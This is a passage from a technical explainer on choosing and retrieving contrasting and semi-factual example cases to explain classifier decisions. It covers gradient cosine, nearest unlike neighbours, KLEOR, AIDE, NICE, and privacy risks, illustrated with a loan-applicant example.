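A bank that buys its model from another company may not be able to inspect the hidden layers, but it does get a score for each applicant. It can then rank the reference set by how close each score is to the query's. It can also add a multiple of the score difference to the feature distance: d(q, x) + 5 × |s(q) − s(x)|, where s is the model's score. Using the What-If Tool's rule for the feature distance, the three rankings for applicant Q, whose score is 0.42, come from these numbers:

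| Applicant | Decision | Feature distance | Score difference | Sum with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| B | approved | 1.4 | 0.13 | 2.05 |
| C | approved | 0.6 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| D | approved | 2.0 | 0.39 | 3.95 |
| E | refused | 3.5 | 0.01 | 3.55 |

Comparing features alone ranks the applicants A, C, B, D, E, which shows an applicant seeking an explanation who had a similar file. Comparing scores alone ranks them E, A, B, C, D, which shows whom the model rated about the same. Using the sum of the two gives A, C, B, E, D, and finds people with both a similar file and a similar rating.

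E has almost the same score as Q and is the least similar applicant in the table. Her low debt may have made up for her low income. Many different combinations of income, debt and housing can lead to the same score. In a reference set of 100,000 applicants with evenly spread scores, about 2,000 would score within 0.01 of Q. Most would have little else in common with her, so showing her one of them would explain very little.

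Neighbours by score are better for checking the model. If the bank wants to know how often people with a score of about 0.42 repay their loans, those 2,000 applicants are the right group to look at, even if their files differ a lot.

With many classes, a program can compare the whole list of output probabilities, which carries more information. Two photographs that a model rates as 60% cat and 40% dog probably have something in common. But a well-trained model is often nearly certain, and then thousands of photographs have practically the same output, so ranking them by the difference between 99.98% and 99.99% is not very meaningful.

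The weight in the sum sets how much a difference in score counts relative to a difference in features. At 5, a score difference of 0.1 counts as much as a housing mismatch. Above about 13, B overtakes C as Q's nearest unlike neighbour, because B's score is closer to hers. Above about 100, the score difference largely determines the ranking, and E comes first. Adding the score difference generally pushes contrastive neighbours down the list and favours those just over the threshold. That is useful if Q wants to see someone who only narrowly got the loan, but the designer should choose the weight with that purpose in mind.

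### Similar gradients

Gradient cosine combines similarity in hidden layers and in predictions without having to choose how much each counts. Training adjusts a model's parameters, such as its connection weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example. The usual loss for a classifier is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the example's label y. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y falls.

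The gradient g is a vector containing the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient cosine of a query q and a reference instance x is cos(g_q, g_x). It is high if training on q and training on x would push the parameters in similar directions. The query has no label, so the program uses the predicted class to compute g_q and the recorded label to compute g_x.

Logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, shows what this measures. It gives each class c a weight vector w_c, computes the scores w_c · x for an input x and converts them into probabilities p_c. We define the residual r as the list of these probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the label is the first class, then r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

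The gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is r_c x, so the full gradient contains every product of an entry of r with an entry of x. For two examples with residuals r and r′ and inputs x and x′:

- The dot product of the gradients is the sum over the classes of r_c r′_c (x · x′), which equals (r · r′)(x · x′).
- The lengths of the gradients are ‖r‖ ‖x‖ and ‖r′‖ ‖x′‖.
- Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

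The gradient cosine is therefore the cosine of the residuals times the cosine of the inputs. Two examples score highly only if their inputs point in the same direction and the model's errors on them do too.

With two classes, the residual cosine is always 1 for two examples with the same label and −1 for two with different labels. Let p be the probability of the first class. If the label is the first class, r = (p − 1, 1 − p) = (1 − p) × (−1, 1). If it is the second, r = (p, −p) = p × (1, −1). The label determines the direction of r, and p affects only its length, which doesn't change the cosine.

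This causes a problem in lending, where incomes and debts are positive. The input cosine is then positive too, so gradient cosine ranks everyone whose label matches Q's predicted class above everyone whose label does not. The bank refused both Q and A, and their files are nearly the same. If A had repaid every loan, however, her label would belong to the approved class, her residual would point the opposite way from Q's, and gradient cosine would put her at the bottom of the list. Gradient cosine favours cases whose labels agree with the query's prediction, whereas a like neighbour has to share the prediction itself. The input cosine also ignores size, so an applicant with exactly double Q's income and debt would count as a perfect match.

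With three or more classes, the residuals also show which wrong classes the model considers likely. Suppose a model gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for truck. A second cat photograph with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 has a residual cosine of 1 with the first, because the model assigns all the remaining probability to dog in both. A third with 0.7, 0 and 0.3 has a residual cosine of only 0.5 with the first, because the remaining probability goes to truck instead.

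In a deep network, the gradient for the final layer factorises in the same way, with penultimate representations in place of the inputs. The full gradient also includes the gradients for all earlier layers, so it can reflect details that the penultimate representation no longer contains.

### Hanawa and colleagues' comparison

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 measures of how relevant a training instance is to a prediction. Nine apply L2 distance, cosine or the dot product to the raw input, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers joined. The other five use gradients. They include gradient cosine, the unnormalised dot product of gradients and the influence function, which estimates the effect of removing a training instance.

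They used two image datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs), two text datasets (questions and news stories) and two tables (vehicles and image segments). On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network. They repeated each experiment 10 times with 500 test instances, and applied three tests:

- **Randomisation.** Rank the training instances by relevance using the trained model, then again using a copy with random parameters. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the measure largely ignores what the model has learned.
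- **Identical class.** Check whether the most relevant training instance has a label that matches the query's predicted class.
- **Identical subclass.** Randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a model to tell these two apart. For queries that it classifies correctly, check whether the most relevant instance comes from the same original class. If a model has learned only "animal" and "vehicle", a cat should still retrieve a cat and not a frog.

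The scores for the class and subclass tests are average success rates:

| Measure | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| L2 distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
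| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which has the best average on both success tests. In one of their news examples, for a headline about John Kerry's lead in a Californian poll, last-layer cosine retrieved a story from the science and technology section about a hurricane approaching Florida. Gradient cosine retrieved a story about a poll that put George W. Bush ahead of Kerry, but so did cosine on the raw words, a simpler measure.

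#### Why dot products fail

The dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them times both their lengths. The query's length is the same in every comparison, so a training instance can score highest because its vector is very long, even if it points in only roughly the same direction as the query's. On CIFAR-10, only a few training images had extremely long gradients, but these were almost the only images ranked nearest by the measures based on dot products of gradients. The same few images came up for many different queries, whatever the query's class.

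Dividing by the vectors' lengths often helps. The cosine version of the influence function scored 0.779 on the class test, against 0.372 for the original. The original may still estimate influence well, but influence is not the same as similarity.

These results are a good reason to change Vertex AI's default, though the default doesn't always fail. The last-layer dot product found a neighbour of the same class as the query every time on MobileNetV2, the largest network in the comparison, but for only 17% of queries on the image segments. A designer can't tell in advance which of these a new model will resemble, and normalising takes almost no extra computation.

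#### How much the scores show

Gradient cosine has a near-perfect class score partly because of how it is defined. The residual cosine uses the label of each training instance and can never be negative when that label matches the query's predicted class. The hidden-layer measures do not use labels. Last-layer cosine would score 1.000 if every training instance with a label other than the predicted class were removed first. None of the 14 measures filters instances this way, so the class test mostly shows that unfiltered hidden-layer searches sometimes retrieve instances of another class.

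It is also debatable whether that is a fault. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users will stop trusting a model if it seems to classify something as a cat because it resembles a dog. But a measure that almost never returns a neighbour from another class hides the mixed neighbourhoods that Hüllermeier treats as a sign of uncertainty.

The subclass test is more informative, because the training labels do not identify the original classes. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine alone did about as well as chance on it, so the information about subclasses must come from the rest of the gradient. Gradient cosine's lead on this test is less secure than it looks from the averages, because its average includes logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so is missing from the hidden-layer averages. Over the seven neural networks alone, gradient cosine averages about 0.72 and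 cosine on all layers about 0.74. The gap is wider on MobileNetV2, where gradient cosine scores 0.54 and cosine on all layers 0.71.

Cosine similarity on all layers failed the randomisation test because its rankings for trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78 on the handwritten digits. On MobileNetV2, the correlation was only 0.02. Last-layer cosine similarity passed overall, even though its correlation reached 0.60 on the image segments. These overall pass-or-fail results are therefore rough, and a designer would do better to repeat the test on the model they want to explain.

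Most interfaces show several neighbours, and getting them all right is harder than getting one right. For the small CIFAR-10 network, all ten nearest instances had the correct class for 92% of queries under gradient cosine and 33% under last-layer cosine. But all ten came from the correct subclass for about 1% of queries under gradient cosine and almost none under last-layer cosine.

The models were also small, with between 38 and 2.2 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Gradient cosine needs more computation and memory as models grow, because each gradient has one number per parameter. Storing gradients for MobileNetV2's 5,000 training images at four bytes per number would take 44 gigabytes, while the penultimate representations, with 1,280 numbers each, would take about 26 megabytes. Hanawa and colleagues could not run the influence function on MobileNetV2 because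 it took too long.

### Newer measures and tests

*NObSP* (2026), like Kenny and Keane's method, compares contributions to the predicted class instead of plain activations. Hidden units often carry overlapping information, so multiplying each unit's activation by its weight can count the same information more than once. *NObSP* therefore estimates each unit's unique contribution to the prediction. This requires a calibration set, for which the researchers used between 1,000 and 5,000 images.

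They tested it with ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. For each of 10,000 queries, they retrieved the eight nearest of 100,000 training images and measured purity, the share of neighbours in the query's class. Mean purity was 0.713 with contributions and 0.654 with raw activations. As with gradient cosine, part of this gain is built in, because the program computes the contributions for the class that the model predicts. The paper defines purity by the predicted class, but its account of the misclassified images makes sense only if purity refers to the true class, so it is unclear exactly what improved. The paper also reports that the mean distance to the neighbours fell by more than half, but the two distances come from different spaces, so comparing them means little.

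For a photograph of a camel that the model classified correctly, the contributions retrieved four camels, while the raw activations also retrieved African elephants. When the model mistook a picket fence for a space heater with 90% confidence, the contributions retrieved four space heaters with similar grids, while the raw activations retrieved two picket fences among the first four neighbours. Someone who saw only the heaters would have had more reason to believe the wrong answer. The researchers suggest looking at both lists, which is good advice for any measure that incorporates the predicted class.

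A neighbour's distance also doesn't show which parts of the two inputs made them close. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) maps the regions in an image that affect its distance from another item. The paper applies the method to image pairs with different degrees of similarity, such as two bees, a bee and a fly, and a flower and a car. It also pairs images with captions, using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. The tests included deleting regions step by step in order of their rank on the map, and randomising the model's parameters to see whether the map changed. Such a map could show whether the dark outline or the pale sky made the bird and the planes close.

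## Finding the nearest case with a different prediction

Once a designer has chosen a distance, finding a contrastive neighbour takes only one extra step, which is to filter by the model's prediction. For a reference set R, the nearest unlike neighbour of the query is

n(q) = argmin d(q, x) over all x in R with f(x) ≠ f(q).

After getting the model's prediction for every reference instance, the program discards the instances whose prediction matches the query's and sorts the rest by distance. For applicant Q, the filter removes A and E. Under the What-If Tool's rule, C is the nearest remaining instance at 0.6, followed by B at 1.4 and D at 2.0. If the bank retrains the model, the program must recompute the predictions, because C's score might fall below 0.5.

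The program should filter by prediction before it selects the nearest cases. If it retrieves the ten nearest applicants and then drops everyone the bank refused, there may be nobody left, since a query far from the decision boundary can have hundreds of neighbours with the same prediction that are closer than the first with a different one. Filtering first always produces a case if the model gives at least one reference instance a different prediction. That case may be very far away, so the user should also see its distance. The What-If Tool lets users plot the distance from a selected instance as an extra feature, and Wexler and colleagues suggest a scatterplot with this distance on one axis. If the other axis showed the model's score, a user could see how many neighbours share the query's prediction before the first one that differs.

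### Filtering by prediction or by label

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) filters by label instead, using the nearest training instance whose label differs from the class the model predicted for the query. NICE, a method in Dandl and colleagues' software package, starts from a correctly classified instance with the desired prediction.

The three filters can return three different people. Suppose that A and B repaid their earlier loans and C did not:

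| Filter | Nearest case | Distance | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs | C | 0.6 | someone like Q whom the model approves |
| Label differs from Q's prediction | A | 0.45 | someone like Q who repaid |
| Prediction differs and is correct | B | 1.4 | someone whom the model approves and who repaid |

The bank refused A, so her file can't show Q what would have led to an approval. It suggests that the model may be wrong about people like Q, which is useful to know if she wants to appeal. C's approval was a mistake in hindsight, but the model approved her, so hers is the file to show Q, along with her label. NICE's stricter filter makes sense if the bank wants to present the approved applicant as an example to follow, though in this case it more than doubles the distance.

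Zhu and colleagues also propose showing contrasting cases only where the classes overlap. Where the classes are well separated, they would show feature-importance scores instead, and where the model had too little training data, they would give no explanation. In their experiments, contrasting cases lay closer to the query where the classes overlapped more. This follows partly from their method, because they filter by label and nearby instances have different labels where classes overlap. The advice is still reasonable, since users learn very little from a contrasting case that is far from the query.

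### Choosing the contrast

When there are more than two classes, the formula accepts any class other than the query's, so the contrast for a photograph classified as a cat might be one classified as a dog. If the user wants to know why the model didn't predict "fox", the program should search only the instances that the model classifies as foxes, even if many dogs are closer.

The package by Dandl and colleagues lets the user choose the class and set a range for its probability. If Q asks for someone who scored at least 0.6, she still gets C, who scored 0.61, but B no longer qualifies. If she asks for at least 0.7, only D remains. A higher threshold avoids contrasts that a slight change in the model would reverse, but the person shown is usually less similar.

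A model that predicts a number has no classes, so the user has to say which predictions count as different. In an example by Dandl and colleagues, a model predicts that a person's blood contains about 343 nanograms of retinol per millilitre, and the user asks for a case with a prediction above 500. The program keeps only the people whose predictions fall in that range. NICE also drops anyone whose prediction misses the measured value by more than a set margin, here 0.5. The range needs some thought, because if the user had asked for anything above 345, the nearest case might have differed from the query in ways that don't matter to anyone.

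The original What-If Tool method returns a single case. Dandl and colleagues extended it to return several, arguing that a larger set is more likely to include one that suits the user's unstated preferences. If Q can't buy a home, C's file is of little practical use to her, but she might be able to reduce her debt to B's level. The nearest few cases can be almost identical, so a designer may want to skip any that repeat the same contrast.

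Showing one case out of many also gives the bank some control over the explanation. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* compares 12 methods on 40 datasets, with more than 192,000 explanations, and reports very high disagreement between them. Someone who can choose among several explanations can include or leave out particular features. A bank that preferred not to discuss housing could show Q only B's file. This would be harder if the bank had to fix the distance, the filter and the number of cases before any applicant asked.

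### From Dasarathy to the What-If Tool

Poché and colleagues trace these methods back to the nearest unlike neighbour, which Dasarathy introduced in 1995 to help estimate confidence in a classifier's decision. The decision is doubtful if this neighbour, the nearest instance of another class, is almost as close as the nearest instance of the predicted class. Researchers in case-based reasoning at first used the nearest unlike neighbour mainly to estimate confidence or to choose some other case to show. In 2006, Cummins and Bridge presented it to users as part of an explanation, under the name "nearest miss". The What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues described in 2019, also does this, although Poché and colleagues say that they know of no other method that does. The tool labels the retrieved case a counterfactual, a term that more often refers to generated inputs.

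Wexler and colleagues demonstrate this method on US census data. They trained a neural network and a linear classifier to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, then loaded data on 500 people from the test set. They picked a person on whom the models disagreed. The neural network gave this person a score of 0.336 for high income, so it predicted low income.

The most similar person whom the network predicted to have a high income was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had a capital gain of $0, compared with the query's $3,411. The lower capital gain was surprising, because you would expect investment profits to indicate a higher income. When the researchers raised the query's capital gain to $20,000, the score did rise, to 0.991.

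They checked this with a partial dependence plot, which shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. As capital gains increased, the linear model's score moved in one direction, but the neural network's changed direction. In the neural network, small gains pointed to a low income and large gains to a high one, while a gain of zero did not count against the person the way a small gain did. About 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, and a few had gains of up to $100,000.

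The retrieved case could not have established this by itself, because age and working hours differed too. It gave the researchers a reason to look at capital gains, and the plot then isolated the effect. The distance rule also helped the tool find this case. A few very large capital gains make the standard deviation large, so a difference of $3,411 adds little to the distance. If the rule had given capital gains more weight, the tool might have returned a different case, and the researchers might not have noticed anything odd.

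### Semi-factuals between the query and the boundary

Semi-factuals, the "even if" cases, show how far the query could move without changing the prediction. To find them, Doyle and colleagues retrieved a set of nearest neighbours and then re-ranked them by how convincing they would be. Aryal and Keane give the formula as

utility(q, x, c) = the sum over the features of w_f × ξ(q_f, x_f, c),

where w_f is a feature's weight and ξ scores how much the difference in that feature strengthens the case for class c. For the hospital patient, ξ would reward a much higher temperature more than a slightly higher one. Experts had to write these scores by hand for every feature and class. In one of the user tests, the researchers had to redefine them halfway through, which suggests that even experts find it hard to predict what will convince people.

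Cummins and Bridge designed KLEOR, short for Knowledge-Light Explanation-Oriented Retrieval, to avoid this work. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour first and then uses it as a guide. According to *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024), they were the first to use a contrasting case in this way, and they regarded the best semi-factual as the one closest to the unlike neighbour and furthest from the query. KLEOR has three variants:

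- **Sim-Miss** picks the instance in the query's class that is most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour.
- **Global-Sim** does the same, but the instance must be closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is.
- **Attr-Sim** applies that comparison to each feature separately and favours instances that pass it on as many features as possible.

A new reference set in which everyone rents, as Q does, illustrates the difference. Q still has an income of 40 and a debt of 12, and the distances again use standard deviations of 10 and 4.

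| Applicant | Income | Debt | Decision | Distance from Q | Distance from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 46 | 12 | approved | 0.6 | 0 |
| G | 43 | 12 | refused | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H | 47 | 12.4 | refused | 0.8 | 0.2 |

F is the nearest unlike neighbour. Sim-Miss returns H, who is closest to F but farther from Q than F is. Global-Sim excludes H, because H's distance from Q is 0.8 and F's is 0.6, and returns G. Attr-Sim also returns G, whose income is between Q's and F's. The bank could then tell Q that it would have refused her even if she had earned 3 thousand more, and F's file would show that 6 thousand more was enough for someone with the same debt.

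Together, G and F seem to place the boundary between incomes of 43 and 46. Cummins and Bridge warned that the boundary may be more complicated than such a pair suggests. Poché and colleagues explain that a line between the two cases can cross the boundary several times. Testing points along that line would help to check whether it does.

KLEOR also differs from Doyle's method by deliberately choosing cases near the boundary. Doyle and colleagues thought these cases are often less useful, because they are more likely to be outliers in their class. If the bank refused G but approved nearly everyone with a similar file, her refusal would look more like an error than a strong precedent. A designer can guard against this by checking what the model predicts for G's own neighbours.

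Aryal and Keane compared the three KLEOR variants with two other methods on seven tabular datasets, most of them about credit, income or health. One method, by Nugent and colleagues, fits a simple model to the instances around the query and picks the like neighbour that this model places closest to the boundary. The other, Aryal and Keane's own baseline, scores each instance by the share of features that match the query's, plus the difference in one key feature as a fraction of the largest available difference. This baseline found the most distant semi-factuals on four of the seven datasets. But on three of the datasets, every case it chose differed from the query in at least three features, which makes an "even if" explanation confusing. KLEOR's cases were closer to the nearest unlike neighbour, as you would expect from how it selects them.

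These scores measure whether the methods find the kind of case their designers wanted, so they don't show which cases are most helpful. Later methods such as PIECE generate the semi-factual instead by changing the query step by step and keeping the last version before the prediction switches.

### AIDE's four groups

A method can also choose contrasting cases by their effect on training. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, estimate the influence of each training instance on the prediction. An instance supports the prediction if removing it would increase the model's loss on the query, and opposes it if removing it would reduce the loss. They then cross this with the instance's label:

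| | Label matches the prediction | Label differs from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the prediction** | support | support by contrast |
| **Opposes the prediction** | oppose by contrast | oppose |

Suppose a model classifies a text message as spam. A similar message labelled as spam supports the prediction. An ordinary message that helps the model tell the two classes apart supports it by contrast. A message much like the query but labelled as ordinary opposes the prediction, because it makes a spam prediction less likely. A spam message that looks nothing like the query can oppose by contrast, by making the query look less typical of spam. A nearest-neighbour search limited to messages labelled as ordinary could return one that supports the prediction or one that opposes it, and would not distinguish between them.

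AIDE first keeps only the instances with unusually strong influence. From each group, it then builds a small set by repeatedly adding the example that most increases a score. The score adds 0.2 times the strength of each example's influence and 0.8 times its similarity to the query, plus 0.5 times the diversity of the set. Similarity is the cosine between the model's representations of two instances, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen examples. The similarity term keeps out mislabelled or odd instances that influence almost every prediction.

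AIDE shows the user different groups depending on what she is trying to do. If the prediction looks correct, it shows support and support by contrast. If the prediction is ambiguous, it shows support and opposition, so that she can compare the two possible answers. If the prediction is wrong, it shows all four groups, so that she can look for mislabelled data or an irrelevant feature that the model has learned.

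To test AIDE, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 French messages, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as ordinary. The explanation for a new French message should include French spam as support and ordinary French messages as opposition. Across three such rules, between 88% and 99% of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, and between 80% and 90% of its opposing examples broke it. Ranking by influence alone did about as well on two of the rules. On the third, about short messages with a question mark, only 52% of the supporting examples chosen by influence alone followed the rule, compared with 88% for AIDE.

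These results are good, but it is unclear how much they depend on influence. AIDE gives similarity four times the weight of influence, and a plain neighbour search with a label filter might also find French spam and ordinary French messages for a French query. Nematov and colleagues compared AIDE with four other influence methods but not with such a search.

### How often good contrasts exist

A method can retrieve a good contrast only if the reference set contains one. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth define a good contrast as one that differs from the query in at most two features. They argue that people learn unfamiliar categories more easily when few features change. C meets this standard, but the loan table has only three features, while real tables often have ten or twenty.

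One study compared every pair of cases from different classes in 20 datasets that case-based reasoning researchers often use. In nearly all the datasets, under 1% of these pairs differed in only one or two features. The highest share was 1.5%, in data about blood alcohol levels. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, about 99.9% of the 177,000 pairs differed in more than four features.

These figures make the shortage look somewhat worse than it is. Keane and Smyth counted two values as different unless they matched exactly, so incomes of 40,000 and 40,001 would count as different. They also counted pairs of cases, but an applicant needs only one good contrast. The 1.5% in the blood alcohol data amounts to about 285,000 pairs among 9,291 cases. A better measure is the share of cases with at least one good contrast. When Keane and Smyth treated values within 1% or 2% of each other as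 equal, this share averaged about 11% over five datasets, so most people who asked for an explanation would still not get a good one.

#### Adapting known pairs

Their remedy is to reuse the good pairs that do exist. Suppose the bank has a refused applicant with an income of 39 and a debt of 13, and an approved one who is identical except for a debt of 9. To explain Q's refusal, the program works as follows:

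1. It finds the known pair whose refused member is most similar to Q.
2. It copies Q's values for the features on which the pair agrees, and the approved member's value for the feature on which the pair differs. The new case has Q's income of 40, rents as she does and has a debt of 9.
3. It runs the model on the new case. If the model approves it, the case is a contrast that differs from Q only in debt.
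4. If the model still refuses it, the program tries the debts of other approved applicants, starting with those most similar to Q, until the prediction changes or there is nobody left to try.

On the five datasets, copying values from the nearest pair raised the share of cases with a good contrast from about 11% to just over 40%. Trying further values raised it to almost 94%. In a wine dataset, the share rose from 6% to almost 90%. On average, the contrasts from the first attempt were about 20% further from the query than the natural ones. When the program could choose the closer of the two results, the average distance fell below that of the natural contrasts on all five datasets.

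Keane and Smyth expect these contrasts to be more plausible than those from blind search, because every value comes from a real case. They probably are, but real values can still form a combination that never occurs, such as a young applicant's age with an older applicant's years of employment. The result is a generated counterfactual, even though the method begins with retrieval.

### Real cases and generated ones

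A generator can often produce a much simpler contrast than the data contain. Dandl and colleagues trained a model on seven features of the German credit data and chose a customer to whom it gave a 38% chance of being a good risk. They then searched for changes that would raise this to at least 60%. One suggestion changed only the size of the loan, from 12,680 to 7,460, and raised the chance to 68%. A customer can understand that at once, and a bank is unlikely to have a past customer who matches her on the other six features. However, a program has to check what it generates, as only 40 of the 82 suggestions from this search reached 60%.

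Generation is riskier with photographs. A pixel change too small for a person to see can reverse a prediction, so the nearest generated contrast may look exactly like the query. Poché and colleagues report that even recent image generators don't consistently produce plausible contrasts. For such data, they describe a choice between real cases, which are simple and plausible, and generated cases, which are closer and differ in fewer ways but rely on a second model to explain the first.

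Because C is a real applicant, the bank also knows whether she repaid, which it can't know for an invented one. But Q may not be able to become like C, who might be twenty years older or work in another profession. The bank could restrict the search to people who match Q on everything she can't change, but this would make good contrasts even rarer. A generated case is usually better for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, provided someone has checked that it is realistic. Someone who wants to see how the bank has treated comparable people needs a real case.

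### Showing a real person's record

C might object to the bank showing her file to a stranger, and deleting her name may not protect her. Suppose the file that Q receives still gives C's age, postcode and occupation. If Q knows a teacher of that age who lives there, she can match the file to C and learn C's income and debts. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack.

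Showing Q only the differences between her file and C's still reveals C's file. If the bank tells Q that the approved applicant earned 1 thousand more, owned her home and was otherwise identical, Q can work out everything in C's file from her own. Someone could also submit many invented applications and collect a different customer's record each time.

Goethals and colleagues propose k-anonymous explanations, which replace the exact record with a broader profile that fits at least k people. For k = 2, the bank could combine B and C into a profile with an income of 41 to 44, a debt of 8 to 12 and any type of housing. This is safer for B and C because Q could no longer tell which details belong to whom. But the explanation is less reliable for Q, because the profile also fits a renter with an income of 41 and a debt of 12, who is almost identical to Q and whom the model would probably refuse.

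*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested this remedy with k = 2 and found the same trade-off. The remedy protected sensitive attributes better in most cases but greatly reduced the share of explanations that still led to the desired prediction. One type of attack still often succeeded against explanations from DiCE, a widely used generator. If everyone who fits a profile has the same secret, such as a past bankruptcy, an attacker learns it without identifying anyone.

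Generated cases don't reveal a whole record, but they can still leak information. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) found that an attacker with only a set of counterfactuals, and no access to the model, can sometimes work out whether a particular person's data helped to train it. Being in a clinic's training data could reveal that someone was a patient, while being in a bank's may mean only that they once applied for a loan.

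The applicant who asks for the explanation also has private details to protect. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) notes that most earlier work protects the institution's model or its stored data, and studies how to retrieve the nearest contrasting case without revealing the applicant's details.

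## Using contrasting cases to locate the decision boundary

A query and its contrastive neighbour get different predictions, so the decision boundary must pass between them. If the features on which they differ are continuous, we can draw a straight line from one case to the other and run the model at any point on it. The model refuses the application at one end and approves it at the other, so the prediction must change somewhere along the way. Under the What-If Tool's L1 rule, a point that is a fraction t of the way along the line is t × d(q, x) from the query. The change therefore happens no further away than the neighbour itself:

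distance from q to the boundary ≤ d(q, x) for any x with f(x) ≠ f(q).

B rents, as Q does, and differs from her only in income and debt. B is 1.4 from Q, so the boundary is at most 1.4 from Q, however complicated the model is. The model approves C, who is only 0.6 from Q, but the same reasoning doesn't apply directly to C because nobody can be partway between renting and owning a home.

The bound is loose where data are sparse. If D were the only approved applicant on file, the bound would be 2.0 instead of 1.4, although the model and its boundary would be the same. Adding cases can tighten the bound and never loosens it, but with many features even a large reference set may contain nobody very close to the query.

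An upper bound also can't show that small changes to the query would leave the prediction unchanged. Even if the nearest approved renter is 1.4 away, a small error in Q's recorded income could still matter. The model might approve a hypothetical applicant only 0.1 away, whom no search of real files would find. To show that the prediction holds within some distance of Q, the bank would have to rule out a change at every point within that distance. This is much harder for a deep network than for a linear classifier, where the L2 distance to the boundary is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector.

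### Halving the gap

The bank can tighten the bound by running the model on the midpoint between Q and B. If the model predicts refusal there, the prediction changes in the half nearer B; otherwise, it changes in the half nearer Q. The bank keeps that half and repeats the procedure, which is called bisection. The table shows the first four steps, assuming that the score rises linearly from 0.42 at Q to 0.55 at B.

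| Step | Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 10 | 0.485 | refused | 0.70 |
| 2 | 43 | 9 | 0.518 | approved | 0.35 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 9.5 | 0.501 | approved | 0.18 |
| 4 | 42.25 | 9.75 | 0.493 | refused | 0.09 |

After ten halvings, the gap has shrunk from 1.4 to about 0.0014, or roughly 4 pounds of income and 4 pounds of debt. The switch lies near an income of 42.5 and a debt of 9.5. Ten runs of the model have cut the upper bound from 1.4 to about 0.86, the distance from Q to this point. The result is also more useful to Q than B's file, because she would need about 2,500 pounds more income and 2,500 pounds less debt, rather than a change of 4,000 pounds in each.

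Bisection finds the boundary in only one direction, and the boundary may be closer in a direction other than the nearest neighbour's. D, the most distant approved applicant in the table, has the same debt as Q and earns 20 thousand more. If the score also rises linearly between Q and D, it reaches 0.5 at an income of about 44.1, which is only 0.41 from Q. Searching towards D would then find the closest point on the boundary. Trying several contrastive neighbours can therefore give a tighter bound.

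Bisection can also miss a crossing when the line crosses the boundary several times. If the model approved incomes between 41 and 41.5 on the line to B, refused those between 41.5 and 42.5, and approved again from 42.5, bisection would test 42 first, get a refusal and never test the lower approved stretch. Testing 100 evenly spaced points would find any stretch longer than a hundredth of the line, but would take ten times as many tests.

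The points on the line may not resemble real data either. An applicant with an income of 42.5 and a debt of 9.5 is ordinary, but the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. The model still assigns it a class, and bisection will still find a point where the class changes, but that point reveals little about how the model treats real photographs.

### Swapping features between two cases

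The bank can't bisect a category such as housing, but it can swap one value for another. C differs from Q in income and housing, so her approval alone doesn't show which of them mattered. If the bank gives Q's file C's housing and changes nothing else, the score rises from 0.42 to 0.60 and the model approves it. If it gives Q's file only C's income, the score rises to 0.43 and the model still refuses, so the change in decision comes from housing.

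Other pairs may be less clear. Either B's income or B's debt might be enough on its own to change Q's prediction, or she might need both. With ten differing features, there are 1,023 ways to swap one or more of them, so a program needs a shortcut.

#### NICE

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) describes an algorithm that copies the features of a correctly classified neighbour into the query one at a time. The algorithm tries each differing feature separately, keeps the swap with the highest reward, and repeats this with the remaining features until the prediction changes. It always finds an answer, because after the last swap the query is identical to the neighbour. With ten differing features, it tries at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 combinations.

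The user chooses one of three rewards. The sparsity reward is the gain in score towards the other class, which tends to keep the number of changes small. The proximity reward divides that gain by the distance the swap adds. The plausibility reward multiplies the gain by the fall in the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders reconstruct typical inputs better than odd ones, so a fall in this error suggests the case has become more realistic.

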